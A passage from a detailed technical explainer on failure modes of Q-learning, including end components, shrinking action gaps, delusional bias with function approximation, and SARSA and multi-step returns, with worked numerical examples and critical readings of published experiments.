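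Ordinary Q-learning corrects such errors because discounting makes the Bellman backup a contraction. Each exact backup of all the estimates reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Chang and Bansal recover a contraction without discounting by measuring each state's error relative to T_s, the longest expected time to the end of the episode from state s under any policy. The error then shrinks by a factor of at most

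β = 1 − 1/max_s T_s.

If no policy can make an episode last more than 100 steps on average, β is 0.99, as it would be with a discount factor of 0.99. If there is an end component, the agent can prolong the episode forever, so T_s is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Chang and Bansal also argue that an end component would trap an exploring agent and prevent it from trying actions elsewhere. An end component does this only if no available action leads out of it. In the wait-or-go task, an ε-greedy agent eventually leaves, and the problem is in its estimates.

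The standard remedy is to collapse each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. This preserves the agent's chance of success, which is the same from every state in a component because the agent can move freely between them. The wait-or-go task reduces to a state where the only action is to go. In a larger component, the agent also needs a route to the chosen exit. Finding the end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

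Three of the nine benchmark problems that Chang and Bansal used contained end components, which they collapsed before training. The better of their two algorithms then converged on all nine problems. This does not show that Q-learning can handle end components, because none remained when learning began. Chang and Bansal describe learning on arbitrary problems as the most pressing next step.

### Shorter time steps, smaller gaps

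An agent that makes more decisions per second has more chances to correct a mistake, so each decision matters less. Suppose the wait-or-go agent discounts at 0.99 per second. The action gap is 0.01 if it decides once a second, about 0.001 at ten decisions a second, and about 0.0001 at a hundred. At all three rates, though, an agent that always waits loses the whole reward.

Leemon Baird identified this collapse in 1994, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved it for a general class of smooth systems. If an action lasts for a short time δt, it can change the state and the reward only by an amount proportional to δt. Hence

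Q^π(s, a) = V^π(s) + O(δt),

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. In the limit, the Q-value is the same for every action and can no longer rank them. Long before that, the error in a neural network's estimates may be larger than the differences between actions.

The theorem holds for the agent's own policy as well as the optimal one, so switching from Q* to Q^π does not solve this problem in smooth systems. The wait-or-go task is an exception because going has an immediate and lasting effect. If the agent has about a 1% chance per second of going, the gap under its own policy is about 0.50 at any decision rate.

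Baird's solution, advantage updating, learns the state value separately from a rescaled advantage:

A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / δt.

In the wait-or-go task, the advantage of waiting is about −0.01 at all three decision rates. Tallec and colleagues extended the method to neural networks. One network estimates V and another estimates A. The program subtracts a correction so that the preferred action always has an advantage of zero. The learning rates have to shrink in proportion to δt. If they shrink faster, learning stops in the limit, and if they shrink more slowly, the network's parameters can grow without bound.

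Exploration needs a similar adjustment. When an ε-greedy agent makes a new random choice every few milliseconds, the effects average out and the agent hardly explores. Tallec and colleagues instead use noise that changes gradually.

Tallec and colleagues compared their method with DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. They adjusted DDPG's discount factor to the time step so that its agents did not become more short-sighted as the step shrank. The new method performed reasonably at every time step on the pendulum, two-legged walker and four-legged ant tasks. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on the ant and half-cheetah tasks, and its pendulum results became more variable. The new method's half-cheetah results still depended on the time step, and the cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the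 half-cheetah's value function may have jumps, which their theory excludes, because the simulated animal can settle into quite different gaits, such as walking on its head.

### Operators that widen the gap

Bellemare and colleagues keep the time step unchanged and lower the values of inferior actions. They start from the mismatch in the cake example, where Q* assumes that the agent will make a mistake only once. Their consistent Bellman operator, a rule for updating a whole set of Q-values, assumes that the agent will repeat any action that returns it to the same state.

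In the wait-or-go task, the new rule replaces Q(wait) with γQ(wait) at each update. This estimate falls to zero, and the action gap grows from 0.01 to 1. The best action's value does not change, so the optimal policy stays the same.

States rarely repeat exactly in a continuous task, but they do if the program approximates them on a coarse grid. Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright and reach a goal 1 km away. Each decision lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes at least 50,000 decisions. A grid cell covers 36 degrees of the bicycle's direction relative to the goal, while a single step typically changes it by less than 0.2 degrees. With the usual Bellman operator, early policies circled the goal forever. The consistent operator needed fewer rounds of updates to produce policies that kept the bicycle upright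 and reached the goal.

For tasks without a grid, they adapted a later method of Baird's called advantage learning. It subtracts part of an action's current gap from the usual backup:

new Q(s, a) = usual backup − κ [max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

where κ is at least 0 and less than 1. In the limit, this divides every action gap by 1 − κ, so κ = 0.9 makes the gap in the wait-or-go task ten times larger. More generally, Bellemare and colleagues prove that an operator preserves optimal behaviour and never narrows the limiting gaps if it meets two conditions. It must not raise a value above the usual backup, and it must not subtract more than a fixed fraction κ of the current gap. The proof requires γ below 1 and a separate, exact value for each state and action.

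A wider gap helps against some errors more than others. Suppose κ is 0.9. If each update adds independent noise, the errors partly cancel, so the noise in the gap grows by a factor of only about 2.3 while the gap itself grows tenfold. If the same error recurs in every update, that error also grows tenfold and can still reverse the choice.

These operators also do not free an agent that is already stuck. If waiting is estimated at 1.5 and going at 1, waiting is the top action and receives no penalty. With the consistent operator, the estimate for waiting takes the same 41 full updates to fall below 1. Advantage learning penalises going, which can prolong the delay, although the theorem guarantees that the best action eventually recovers.

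Bellemare and colleagues also tested advantage learning on 60 Atari games by changing only DQN's update rule. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. A variant that also favours repeating the previous action scored significantly higher on 35 and lower on one. Advantage learning raised the median score by 8.4% and the average by 27.0%, so a minority of games contributed much of the gain. The experiment does not isolate stalling as the cause of DQN's lower scores. Both new rules also produced lower and more realistic value estimates, and Bellemare and colleagues suspect that they reduce overestimation.

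*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) develops a clipped version of advantage learning and cites an earlier gap-increasing method for evaluating a fixed policy.

### What discounting and step costs change

The simplest ways to discourage delay are to discount rewards or penalize each step. Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at random. With γ = 0.99, the agent behaves as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last. Staying in any region forever is then no longer safe, so the tie disappears and false estimates decay.

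The same discount can lead the agent to take unnecessary risks. Suppose one route always reaches the target but takes many steps, while another has a 50% chance of reaching it immediately and a 50% chance of permanent failure. At γ = 0.99, the gamble looks better once the safe route is 69 steps long, because 0.99^69 is just under 0.5. To prefer a safe route of 1,000 steps, the agent needs a discount factor above about 0.9993. The difference in value between waiting and going would then be less than 0.0007, so a very small error could make the agent stall.

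No discount factor works for every task. Chang and Bansal cite a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves the optimal policy. Other translations work only if a parameter exceeds a threshold that depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know.

A penalty for each step can break the tie without discounting. If each wait subtracts 0.01 and γ is 1, waiting is worth 0.99. An initial estimate of 1.5 falls by 0.01α per wait, so the agent goes after about 50 waits at α = 1 or about 500 at α = 0.1. The cliff grid subtracts 1 point per move, so the Q-learning agent there has a reason to hurry. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes problems where every action carries a penalty and the agent can collect the goal reward only once. Maximising the undiscounted total is a sound objective in many of them, for example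 when the agent can reach the goal with certainty.

Step penalties also favour quick gambles. If the goal is worth 1 and each step has a penalty of 0.01, an immediate 50% chance of success is better than a route that is sure to succeed but takes more than 50 steps. Penalties can even make giving up better than reaching the goal. A 150-step route has a net value of −0.5, so an agent that can end the episode without a penalty would do better to end it at once. Discounting alone cannot make giving up better, because it never makes a positive reward negative.

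Chang and Bansal give a milder case in which one action reaches the target immediately and another reaches it with certainty through a long chain of states. The two actions are equally good for reachability, but a step penalty makes the direct one better. If the designer cares about speed, the penalty reflects a real preference. Otherwise it is there only to prevent stalling, and a smaller penalty distorts the objective less but also leaves a smaller action gap.

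Another option is to make reaching the goal a separate requirement. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) starts with a policy that already reaches the goal with a guaranteed probability, perhaps by an inefficient route. The agent then learns to get more reward while preserving that guarantee, so preventing stalling does not depend on the reward alone. But the designer needs such a policy before learning begins.

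## When the network cannot represent the assumed behaviour

In the wait-or-go task, the agent could have gone at any time, but other agents fall short of V* because their networks cannot represent the best behaviour.

A program can store a separate estimate for each state and action only in small tasks. In larger ones it uses a function approximator, such as a neural network, which computes every Q-value from shared parameters θ. Adjusting θ to correct one estimate changes others too. The shared parameters also limit which combinations of choices the greedy policy can make. A policy is expressible if some setting of θ produces it.

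The Q-learning backup does not account for this limit. It picks the highest-valued next action separately in each update, even if no setting of the parameters could lead the agent to make all of those choices. When a value estimate depends on such a combination of choices, the resulting error is called delusional bias, a term introduced in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* by Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018).

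### A route the agent cannot follow

Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four states in a row, s1 to s4. The agent starts in s1 and can continue or stop in each state. Continuing leads to the next state, except in s4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in s1 gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to s4; otherwise the episode ends. Stopping in any other state ends the episode without a reward. Rewards are not discounted.

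The approximator describes each state-action pair by two numbers, called features. It multiplies them by the parameters θ1 and θ2, respectively, and adds the results to get the Q-value. For example, continuing from s1 has the features (0.8, 0), so its Q-value is 0.8θ1. All the Q-values are listed below.

| State | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.8θ1 | θ2 |
| s2 | 0.8θ1 | 0 |
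| s3 | −θ1 | 0 |
| s4 | −θ1 | θ2 |

The optimal policy continues in every state and earns 2, but the agent cannot express it because continuing from s2 requires a positive θ1 and continuing from s3 requires a negative one. The best expressible policy, given by θ = (−2, 0.5), stops in s1 and continues from s4 if it gets there. Its value is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning doesn't find this policy. If the agent explores by taking each action half the time, the parameters settle at about (−0.235, 0.279). In s4, the learned value is then 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for continuing, so the greedy agent stops there. It misses the reward of 2, and its expected return is 0.3.

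The cause is the update for continuing from s2. At θ1 = −0.235, the highest-valued action in s3 is to continue, so the target is 0.235. The current estimate is 0.8 × (−0.235) = −0.188, so the update raises θ1 to bring the estimate closer to the target. But a higher θ1 lowers the value of continuing from s3, which the target is based on, and from s4, where the agent should continue.

An agent that continues from s2 has to stop in s3, so a consistent target would be 0. The estimate would then be too low by 0.188 instead of 0.423, and the update would increase θ1 by less than half as much. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the best expressible policy once it avoids the inconsistent backup. The parameters settle at about (−0.308, 0.282), which makes continuing from s4 the better choice.

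Training in a different order can produce a worse result. Suppose the program fits its estimates to data from s4, then s3, s2 and s1. After the first two batches, θ1 is −2 and the estimated value of continuing from s3 is correctly 2. To give continuing from s2 the same value, the program needs 0.8θ1 = 2, so it raises θ1 to 2.5. The estimated value of continuing from s1 is then also 2, but the estimate for s3 has fallen to −2.5. The agent therefore continues from s1 and s2, then stops in s3 and earns nothing.

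### Approximation error, overestimation and divergence

Even with the consistent target, the estimate for continuing from s4 is 0.308, although the true value is 2. This is ordinary approximation error, since two parameters can't fit all the targets at once. It does no harm here because the actions are still in the right order. Delusional bias is an error in the targets themselves. The two errors interact because approximation shrinks the estimated advantage of continuing from s4 to less than 0.03, when the true advantage is 2, so a modest error in the targets is enough to reverse the choice.

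Delusional bias also differs from the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy value estimates. It can occur even when rewards and transitions are deterministic, and double Q-learning does not remove it.

The estimates converge in the four-state task, but delusional bias can also make them diverge, meaning they grow without limit. In a task with two states, A and B, the agent can stay or switch and never receives a reward. The Q-function has one parameter, θ. Staying in B has a Q-value of 3θ, and the other three choices have a value of θ, with a tiny advantage for staying in A. Setting θ to 0 gives exactly the right values.

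If θ starts positive, the agent prefers to stay wherever it is. The target for switching from A to B is γ × 3θ, the discounted value of then staying in B, while the current estimate is θ. If γ = 0.99 and the agent switches 10% of the time, this update outweighs the others and θ keeps growing. But a greedy agent switches from A only if θ is negative, and it then also switches from B. The target consistent with that behaviour is γθ, slightly below the estimate, so θ would shrink to 0.

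Delusional bias can also make the correct discount factor a poor choice for training, which Lu and colleagues call the discounting paradox. In one of their examples, the approximator can express only two policies, always taking action 1 or always taking action 2. Suppose the first earns a total of 1.9 and the second earns 2, while taking action 1 and then action 2 would earn 2.1. With γ = 1, the correct discount factor here, Q-learning values action 1 at the 2.1 from the mixed route, so it learns to take action 1 everywhere and earns 1.9. With γ = 0, it uses only the immediate reward, which is higher for action 2, so it learns to take action 2 everywhere and earns 2.

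### Keeping track of the choices behind a value

To remove the bias, an algorithm has to track which choices each value depends on. Lu and colleagues call a set of choices policy-consistent if at least one setting of the parameters produces all of them. Their algorithms store several values for the same action, each paired with the set of parameter settings for which it is correct. This pairing is called an information set.

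Policy-class value iteration uses information sets when the transition probabilities are known. Unlike ordinary value iteration, which keeps only the highest value in each state, it keeps a value for every consistent combination of choices and takes the maximum only when it reaches the start. In the four-state task, working backwards from s4 gives these entries.

| State | Choices the value depends on | Value |
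|---|---|---|
| s4 | continue from s4 | 2 |
| s4 | stop in s4 | 0 |
| s3 | continue from s3 and s4 | 2 |
| s3 | continue from s3, stop in s4 | 0 |
| s3 | stop in s3 | 0 |
| s2 | continue from s2, stop in s3 | 0 |
| s2 | stop in s2 | 0 |
| s1 | stop in s1, continue from s4 | 0.5 |
| s1 | stop in s1 and s4 | 0.3 |
| s1 | continue from s1, with any consistent choices later | 0 |

Continuing from s2 initially inherits all three entries from s3, including the value of 2. Two of them require the agent to continue from both s2 and s3, which no value of θ1 allows, so the algorithm deletes them. At s1 it picks the highest remaining value, 0.5, and searches for parameters that satisfy the choices attached to it.

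Policy-class Q-learning does the same with sampled experience. It backs up values separately for each information set, using the value of the next state under the same parameter settings. It splits an information set when a new state requires a further choice.

Lu and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to the correct value of every expressible policy and return the best such policy for the given start state. The proofs assume that the program stores the values in a table, so the approximator restricts the agent's choices but adds no error to the values. The proof for policy-class Q-learning also assumes the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

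Both algorithms rely on a procedure that checks whether any parameter setting would produce a given list of choices. For a linear approximator, this means solving a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can do efficiently. For neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

The number of information sets depends on the approximator's capacity, which Lu and colleagues measure by its VC-dimension. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which the approximator can produce every possible pattern of answers. Here each question asks whether one action has a higher value than another in a given state. With n states, m actions and a VC-dimension of d, the bound on the number of distinct policies grows as

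[n × m(m − 1)/2]^d.

For a fixed d, this expression is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but it can still be very large. With 100 states, 4 actions and a linear approximator with 10 features, it is 600^10, or about 6 × 10^27. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^60 or so policies that a table could express, but far too many to store. The actual number may be much smaller, depending on which states can be reached from which.

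In the published NIPS reviews of *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018), one reviewer considered the algorithm too complex to apply immediately to interesting problems. Lu and colleagues tested it on small grids. The agent started in the top left corner and could earn rewards of 1, 2 and 10 in the other three corners, with the 10 at the bottom right. They gave a linear approximator 4 random features on a 4 × 4 grid and 5 on a 5 × 5 grid, and repeated each test with ten sets of features. The standard methods produced policies with a value of zero in 9 of the 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. Policy-class value iteration came close to the unrestricted optimum, and policy-class Q-learning performed about as well. Random features are a severe test, though, because they are unrelated to the grid's layout.

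### ConQUR

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to neural networks. Its method penalizes inconsistency instead of forbidding it, and explores a limited number of alternative choices instead of keeping them all.

The penalty compares the network's current estimates with the choices behind its earlier targets. Whenever the program computes a target, it records the next state s′ and the action σ(s′) whose value it used. If B is the collection of these records, the penalty is

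C(B) = Σ_(s′∈B) Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, σ(s′))).

Suppose an earlier target assumed that the agent would turn left in some state, and the network now gives left a value of 5 and right a value of 7. That record adds 2 to the penalty, C(B). If left still had the highest value, the record would add nothing. Training minimises the usual squared error between estimates and targets plus λC(B), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

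The penalty alone would not correct the four-state counterexample. Once Q-learning has settled there, its targets assume that the agent stops in s2, continues from s3 and stops in s4. The current estimates favour these same actions, so the penalty for them is zero. The conflict is between continuing from s2, the action being updated, and continuing from s3, the action assumed in its target. The penalty covers the choices in next states but, unlike the original algorithms, does not check them against the action being updated.

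The search can escape this situation because it also tries choices that do not have the highest value. ConQUR keeps a tree of alternative approximators, each with its own record of past choices. In an expansion phase, it copies a promising approximator several times and samples the next actions for each copy, giving higher-valued actions a higher probability. It then trains the copies for several rounds with the usual maximum and the penalty, ranks them by training loss and expands the best ones again. In the counterexample, a copy whose targets assume that the agent continues from s4 would be penalised for preferring to stop there, which pushes it towards the better policy.

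### Results on Atari games

Su and colleagues first added the penalty, without the search, to DQN and to double DQN, which uses double Q-learning. They trained both on 19 Atari games with five values of λ. With the best λ for each game, their table of scores shows an improvement over DQN in 15 games and over double DQN in 17. But choosing the best of five settings after seeing the scores favours the penalty. With λ fixed at 0.5, the penalty improved on each baseline in 11 of the 19 games. If it had no effect and each game were a coin toss, a result at least this good against a given baseline would occur about a third of the time.

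The full method started from DQN networks already trained on 200 million frames of each of 59 games. Su and colleagues froze every layer except the last, so that any gain would come from better use of existing features. They retrained the last layer on 4 million more frames with 16 approximators at a time. The average score rose by 189% over the pre-trained networks.

Much of that increase could come from the extra training or from having 16 attempts. Su and colleagues therefore also trained 16 ordinary DQN copies from the same starting point, without the penalty, a baseline they call multi-DQN. ElevatorAction was one of the games with the largest gains over the pre-trained network, with ConQUR scoring 24.67 compared with 0, but multi-DQN scored 28.67.

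| ConQUR's score compared with multi-DQN | Games |
|---|---|
| At least 10% higher | 16 |
| 1–10% higher | 19 |
| Within 1% | 16 |
| More than 1% lower | 8 |

The average improvement over multi-DQN was 24.5%, but the median was between 1% and 10%. In a smaller experiment with 8 approximators, Su and colleagues report a mean gain of 19.6%, excluding games where the baseline scored zero. Most of this gain came from Venture, where ConQUR scored 15.41 and the baseline 1.50, an increase of more than 900% even though both scores were very low. Without Venture, the mean gain is about 3%, which is also roughly the median.

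A stronger penalty did not always help. In Alien, scores rose as λ went from 1 to 10 but fell at higher values, and in Atlantis they got worse as λ increased. Early choices are based on inaccurate estimates, so making the network keep them can preserve mistakes.

### How much it matters in large networks

If a task has enough states and actions, any approximator with a finite VC-dimension cannot express some combinations of choices. Lu and colleagues conclude that larger networks, more data and more computation do not resolve the problem. Their argument shows that inconsistent combinations exist, but not how often backups use them or how often they change the agent's choice. In a fixed task with finitely many states, a network large enough to express every policy would have no delusional bias, just as a table has none.

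Su and colleagues treat any improvement over Q-learning as strong evidence that delusional bias was present, but they do not count how often a target depends on incompatible choices. Their penalty also discourages the network from changing its preferred actions, which could make training more stable even without the bias.

The paper's results for DQN and double DQN allow a rough check of whether the penalty works mainly by making the assumed next actions consistent. DQN computes its targets with a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. Between updates, all the assumed next actions come from this copy, so they follow a single policy that the network can represent. Double DQN chooses them with the current network, which changes at every training step, so its choices could be far less consistent. If the penalty worked mainly by making the choices consistent, it should help double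 DQN more. At λ = 0.5, it improved on DQN and on double DQN in the same number of games, although this count doesn't measure the size of the gains.

The bias is also easier to find in the experiment with frozen layers than when the whole network is trained. The last layer takes 512 inputs and Atari games have at most 18 actions, so training could adjust at most about 9,200 of the network's roughly 1.7 million parameters. Training only the last layer greatly reduces the range of policies the network can express, which makes incompatible choices more likely.

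Lu and colleagues looked for the discounting paradox in four Atari games by training DQN with discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99. In Space Invaders, the network trained with a discount factor of about 0.967 earned 29.7% more undiscounted reward than the one trained with about 0.989. This result is consistent with the paradox, but a lower discount factor also makes Q-learning more stable, so the experiment does not establish that delusional bias was the cause.

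One could measure delusional bias directly by collecting the actions that a network's targets assume and testing whether any single parameter setting would select them all. If every layer except a linear last one is frozen, this test means solving the same system of inequalities that policy-class Q-learning solves. Neither paper reports such a test on Atari. Both also predate today's much larger networks, so the argument that delusional bias matters in those networks relies on theory and on indirect results from smaller ones.

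Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, regard delusional bias as closely related to a broader problem. Training makes values accurate for states the current policy visits, but choosing a better policy requires values for states it seldom or never visits. Shared parameters can make those values almost arbitrary.

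In their worst case, the agent chooses once between a left path through states B and D and a right path through C and E. The approximator has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value. The true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. No reward comes before B or C, so going right is better by 2.

An agent that goes right learns the correct values for C and E. But B shares its value with E, so the left path appears to be worth 3 and the right path only 2. The agent switches to the left path and learns the correct values for B and D. Now C shares D's value of −1, so the agent keeps going left and earns 0. From any initial policy, the algorithm ends up with the worse of the two paths.

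The program in this example fits the complete returns of the agent's own policy, so none of its targets come from estimated values. It never assumes better behaviour than the agent delivers, so removing inconsistent backups would not help. Its values are exact for every state the agent visits. Young and Sutton suggest that training on a fixed distribution of states might reduce the problem, but that distribution can limit how good the policy becomes.

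## Learning the value of the policy the agent follows

The most direct way to stop a backup from assuming better behaviour than the agent delivers is to base the backup on the agent's own behaviour. SARSA uses the value of the next action the agent takes, Expected SARSA averages the values of the actions it might take, and multi-step returns include a sequence of recorded rewards. Each can correct the choice that Q-learning gets wrong in the hallway task. But the resulting values are valid only for the behaviour used to compute them, so an agent that has since improved may keep avoiding a goal it could now reach.

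### Sampling the next action or averaging over it

In the hallway task, SARSA's target varies with the button that the agent presses next. Expected SARSA removes this source of noise by averaging over the policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

For an ε-greedy agent, the sum equals (1 − ε) times the highest next Q-value plus ε times the average next Q-value. In the panel room, the highest is 10 and the average is 1. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 7.38 on every visit, which is the average of SARSA's targets. When ε = 0, the formula becomes the Q-learning backup.

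To compute the average, the program needs the probability of each action. An ε-greedy agent has its own ε, but how often a worn motor or a supervisor will change its actions may be unknown. If the average leaves out those changes, the program repeats the mistake of Virtual Sarsa. SARSA doesn't need these probabilities as long as it records the action the environment received.

### What SARSA converges to

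In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved two results about SARSA, one for exploration that fades and one for exploration that continues. Both assume finitely many states and actions, a separate stored estimate for each state-action pair, and rewards with finite variance. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The learning rates for each pair must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, which holds if the rate is one divided by the number of updates to that pair so far.

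With fading exploration, SARSA's estimates converge to Q* and its policy becomes optimal. The agent has to try every action infinitely often in every state and yet become greedy in the limit, a combination that Singh and colleagues abbreviate as GLIE. The proof splits SARSA's target into the Q-learning target plus a correction:

γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ].

The correction is zero when the next action is greedy and negative when it is inferior. As exploration fades, inferior actions become rare, so the average correction shrinks to zero and the rest of the proof is the same as for Q-learning. This step requires the estimates to stay bounded. Singh and colleagues show that they do by bounding them between the estimates of two Q-learning processes that update the same state-action pairs in the same order, one using the maximum over next actions and the other the minimum.

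One schedule that qualifies is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and c is between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring. A schedule of 1/n(s)² would shrink too fast. Its sum is about 1.64, so the agent would take fewer than two exploratory actions per state on average.

If ε stays fixed, SARSA converges to the values of the best policy available to an agent that explores at that rate. It cannot reach Q*, because its targets always include some random actions. Singh and colleagues prove this convergence for any rule, including ε-greedy, that ranks the actions and gives each rank a fixed probability, with better ranks at least as likely as worse ones.

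The proof of optimality uses a second decision process in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions. Every policy in this second process corresponds to a policy of equal value that the exploring agent can follow. The best ranking assigns the highest probabilities to the highest-valued actions, which is how the agent already ranks them.

Their example is a three-state task in which one state allows a risky action. Without exploration, heading for that state is worth 75.8 and the alternative is worth 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the alternative is better. SARSA switches to the alternative but Q-learning does not, although the mistake loses only 0.2 in this task.

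Singh and colleagues call the fixed-exploration result "somewhat self-contradictory" because the learning rates have to fall to zero, so the agent eventually explores without being able to learn from it. A constant learning rate avoids this, but the estimates then fluctuate instead of converging.

### A goal that is worth avoiding for a while

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 outside a room, or enter the room, where the right action gives 10 and the wrong one −10. Rewards are not discounted, and entering gives no reward in itself. An ε-greedy agent that knows the right action takes the wrong one with probability ε/2, so entering is worth

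10(1 − ε/2) − 10(ε/2) = 10(1 − ε).

Q-learning values entering the room at 10 regardless of ε, so it always ranks entering above taking the reward of 1 outside. SARSA values entering at 10(1 − ε), so it ranks the outside reward higher when ε exceeds 0.9. Staying outside is correct for an agent that will keep exploring at that rate.

At ε = 0.95, the agent also gains very little by aiming for the outside reward. Its preference hardly affects what it does, because it enters the room almost half the time whatever it prefers. An agent that aims for the room averages about 0.74 per episode, and one that aims for the outside reward averages about 0.76. If exploration then stops and the agent still stays outside, it gets 1 per episode instead of 10.

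Whether the avoidance lasts depends on how often the agent enters again. Suppose it has entered 1,000 times at ε = 0.95 and its estimate for entering is 0.5. The learning rate is one divided by the number of entries, so the estimate is the average of all the targets so far. If ε then falls to 0.1 and new entries give an average target of 9, the estimate takes 63 more entries to rise above 1. The agent now enters only through random exploration, in 5% of episodes, so it will need about 1,260 episodes before it prefers entering.

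| New exploration rate | Entries needed | Share of episodes with an entry | Episodes before the agent prefers the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 5% | about 1,260 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 0.5% | about 11,400 |
| 0 | 56 | none | never |

A constant learning rate of 0.1 shortens this a great deal, because one successful entry would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 1.45 and the agent would prefer the room from then on. At ε = 0, the agent still never enters the room, so it has no entry to learn from.

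The convergence theorem does not rule out a very long wait either. Under the schedule ε = c/n(s), an agent that prefers to stay outside will enter by chance fewer than four times, on average, between its thousandth and its millionth visit. The agent is guaranteed to enter infinitely many times, but most of those entries would happen long after any realistic training run had ended.

The exploration schedule therefore matters much more for SARSA than for Q-learning. A high exploration rate makes the agent avoid things it could do well once it stopped exploring, but *On-Policy Learning* points out that an agent that explores less takes longer to find a good policy. The paper's example of useful caution is a robot that learns to stay away from the top of a staircase. This caution is justified while the robot makes random movements, but the robot may need to go near the stairs once it stops making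 them.

### Multi-step returns

A one-step backup passes information about a reward back by one state at a time. If the only reward lies at the end of a corridor of 20 moves, an agent that updates once after each move needs 20 trips before the estimate for the first move changes. A multi-step return is faster because it adds up n observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n max_a Q(s_n, a).

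With n = 3, the same corridor takes seven trips.

The observed rewards in an n-step return depend on what the agent did. The first action causes no problem because its value is the one being updated, but the next n − 1 actions came from the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The target assumes a greedy choice only after those actions. An "uncorrected" return ignores this difference, so the values learned from it in the long run are those of an agent that alternates between n − 1 actions of the behaviour policy and one greedy action. In the room task, a two-step return from outside is the reward that the agent received inside. It averages 10(1 − ε), as under SARSA, even though the program still takes a maximum wherever it uses an estimate.

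Rainbow used three-step returns in the whisky-and-gold task and avoided the whisky. A three-step target includes two noisy moves for every greedy one. After drinking, it would therefore include about seven extra steps to the gold, and the penalty for those steps would outweigh the whisky's 5 points.

Instead of choosing one n, Peng's Q(λ) averages over all of them, with weights set by a number λ between 0 and 1. Its target has a compact recursive form:

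G_t = r_t + γ [ (1 − λ) max_a Q(s_(t+1), a) + λG_(t+1) ].

At λ = 0 this is the Q-learning target, and at λ = 1 it is the whole observed return. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with a fixed behaviour policy μ and exact backups, the values converge to those of the best policy that follows μ with probability λ and a freely chosen policy with probability 1 − λ. This limit differs from the hybrid of Q^μ and Q* that Sutton and Barto conjectured in 1998, because the freely chosen policy is optimised on the assumption that the agent will keep following μ part of the time.

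When the agent is ε-greedy and its preferred actions have settled, following the ε-greedy policy with probability λ and the greedy policy otherwise is the same as following an ε-greedy policy with exploration rate λε. Peng's Q(λ) therefore learns the value of a policy that explores less than the agent does but more than Q-learning assumes. In the room task, entering is worth 10(1 − λε) under this policy.

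A larger λ brings the values closer to those of the policy the agent follows and speeds up convergence. Each exact backup multiplies the error by at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). The table below gives the value of entering the room at ε = 0.95, and the number of exact backups that guarantees a tenfold reduction in error in a general task with γ = 0.99.

| λ | Exploration rate in the target | Value of entering | Backups for a tenfold reduction |
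|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | about 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 5.25 | about 115 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 1.45 | about 24 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 |

Only the agent with λ = 1 stays outside. The others enter, although outside would be marginally better for them at this exploration rate.

Correcting the returns makes it possible to learn Q* instead of the value of the behaviour policy. Watkins' Q(λ), from 1989, stops using observed rewards at the agent's first non-greedy action and uses the maximum estimated action value instead. With four actions, the agent takes a non-greedy action about once in 13 steps when ε = 0.1 and about twice in three when ε = 0.9. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, notes that importance sampling, the standard correction in other off-policy methods, does not prevent this early cutoff. It weights each recorded action by how likely the target policy is to take it relative to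 the behaviour policy. A greedy target policy never takes a non-greedy action, so the weight is zero and the return ends where Watkins' does.

Another approach keeps the full sequence and corrects for the difference between the target and behaviour policies at each step. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) proves that this converges to the target policy's value when the total difference in action probabilities is below (1 − γ)/(λγ) in every state. With two actions, λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and a greedy target, ε must be below about 1%. Kozuno and colleagues constructed a task where a greedy version of this method, run on a fixed behaviour policy, switches endlessly between an optimal policy and an inferior one.

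### Why biased returns often do well

Many deep reinforcement learning programs use uncorrected returns anyway. Rainbow uses n-step returns, and the more recent Parallelized Q-Networks uses Peng's Q(λ). According to Daley, several experiments have found that leaving out the correction often gives better results.

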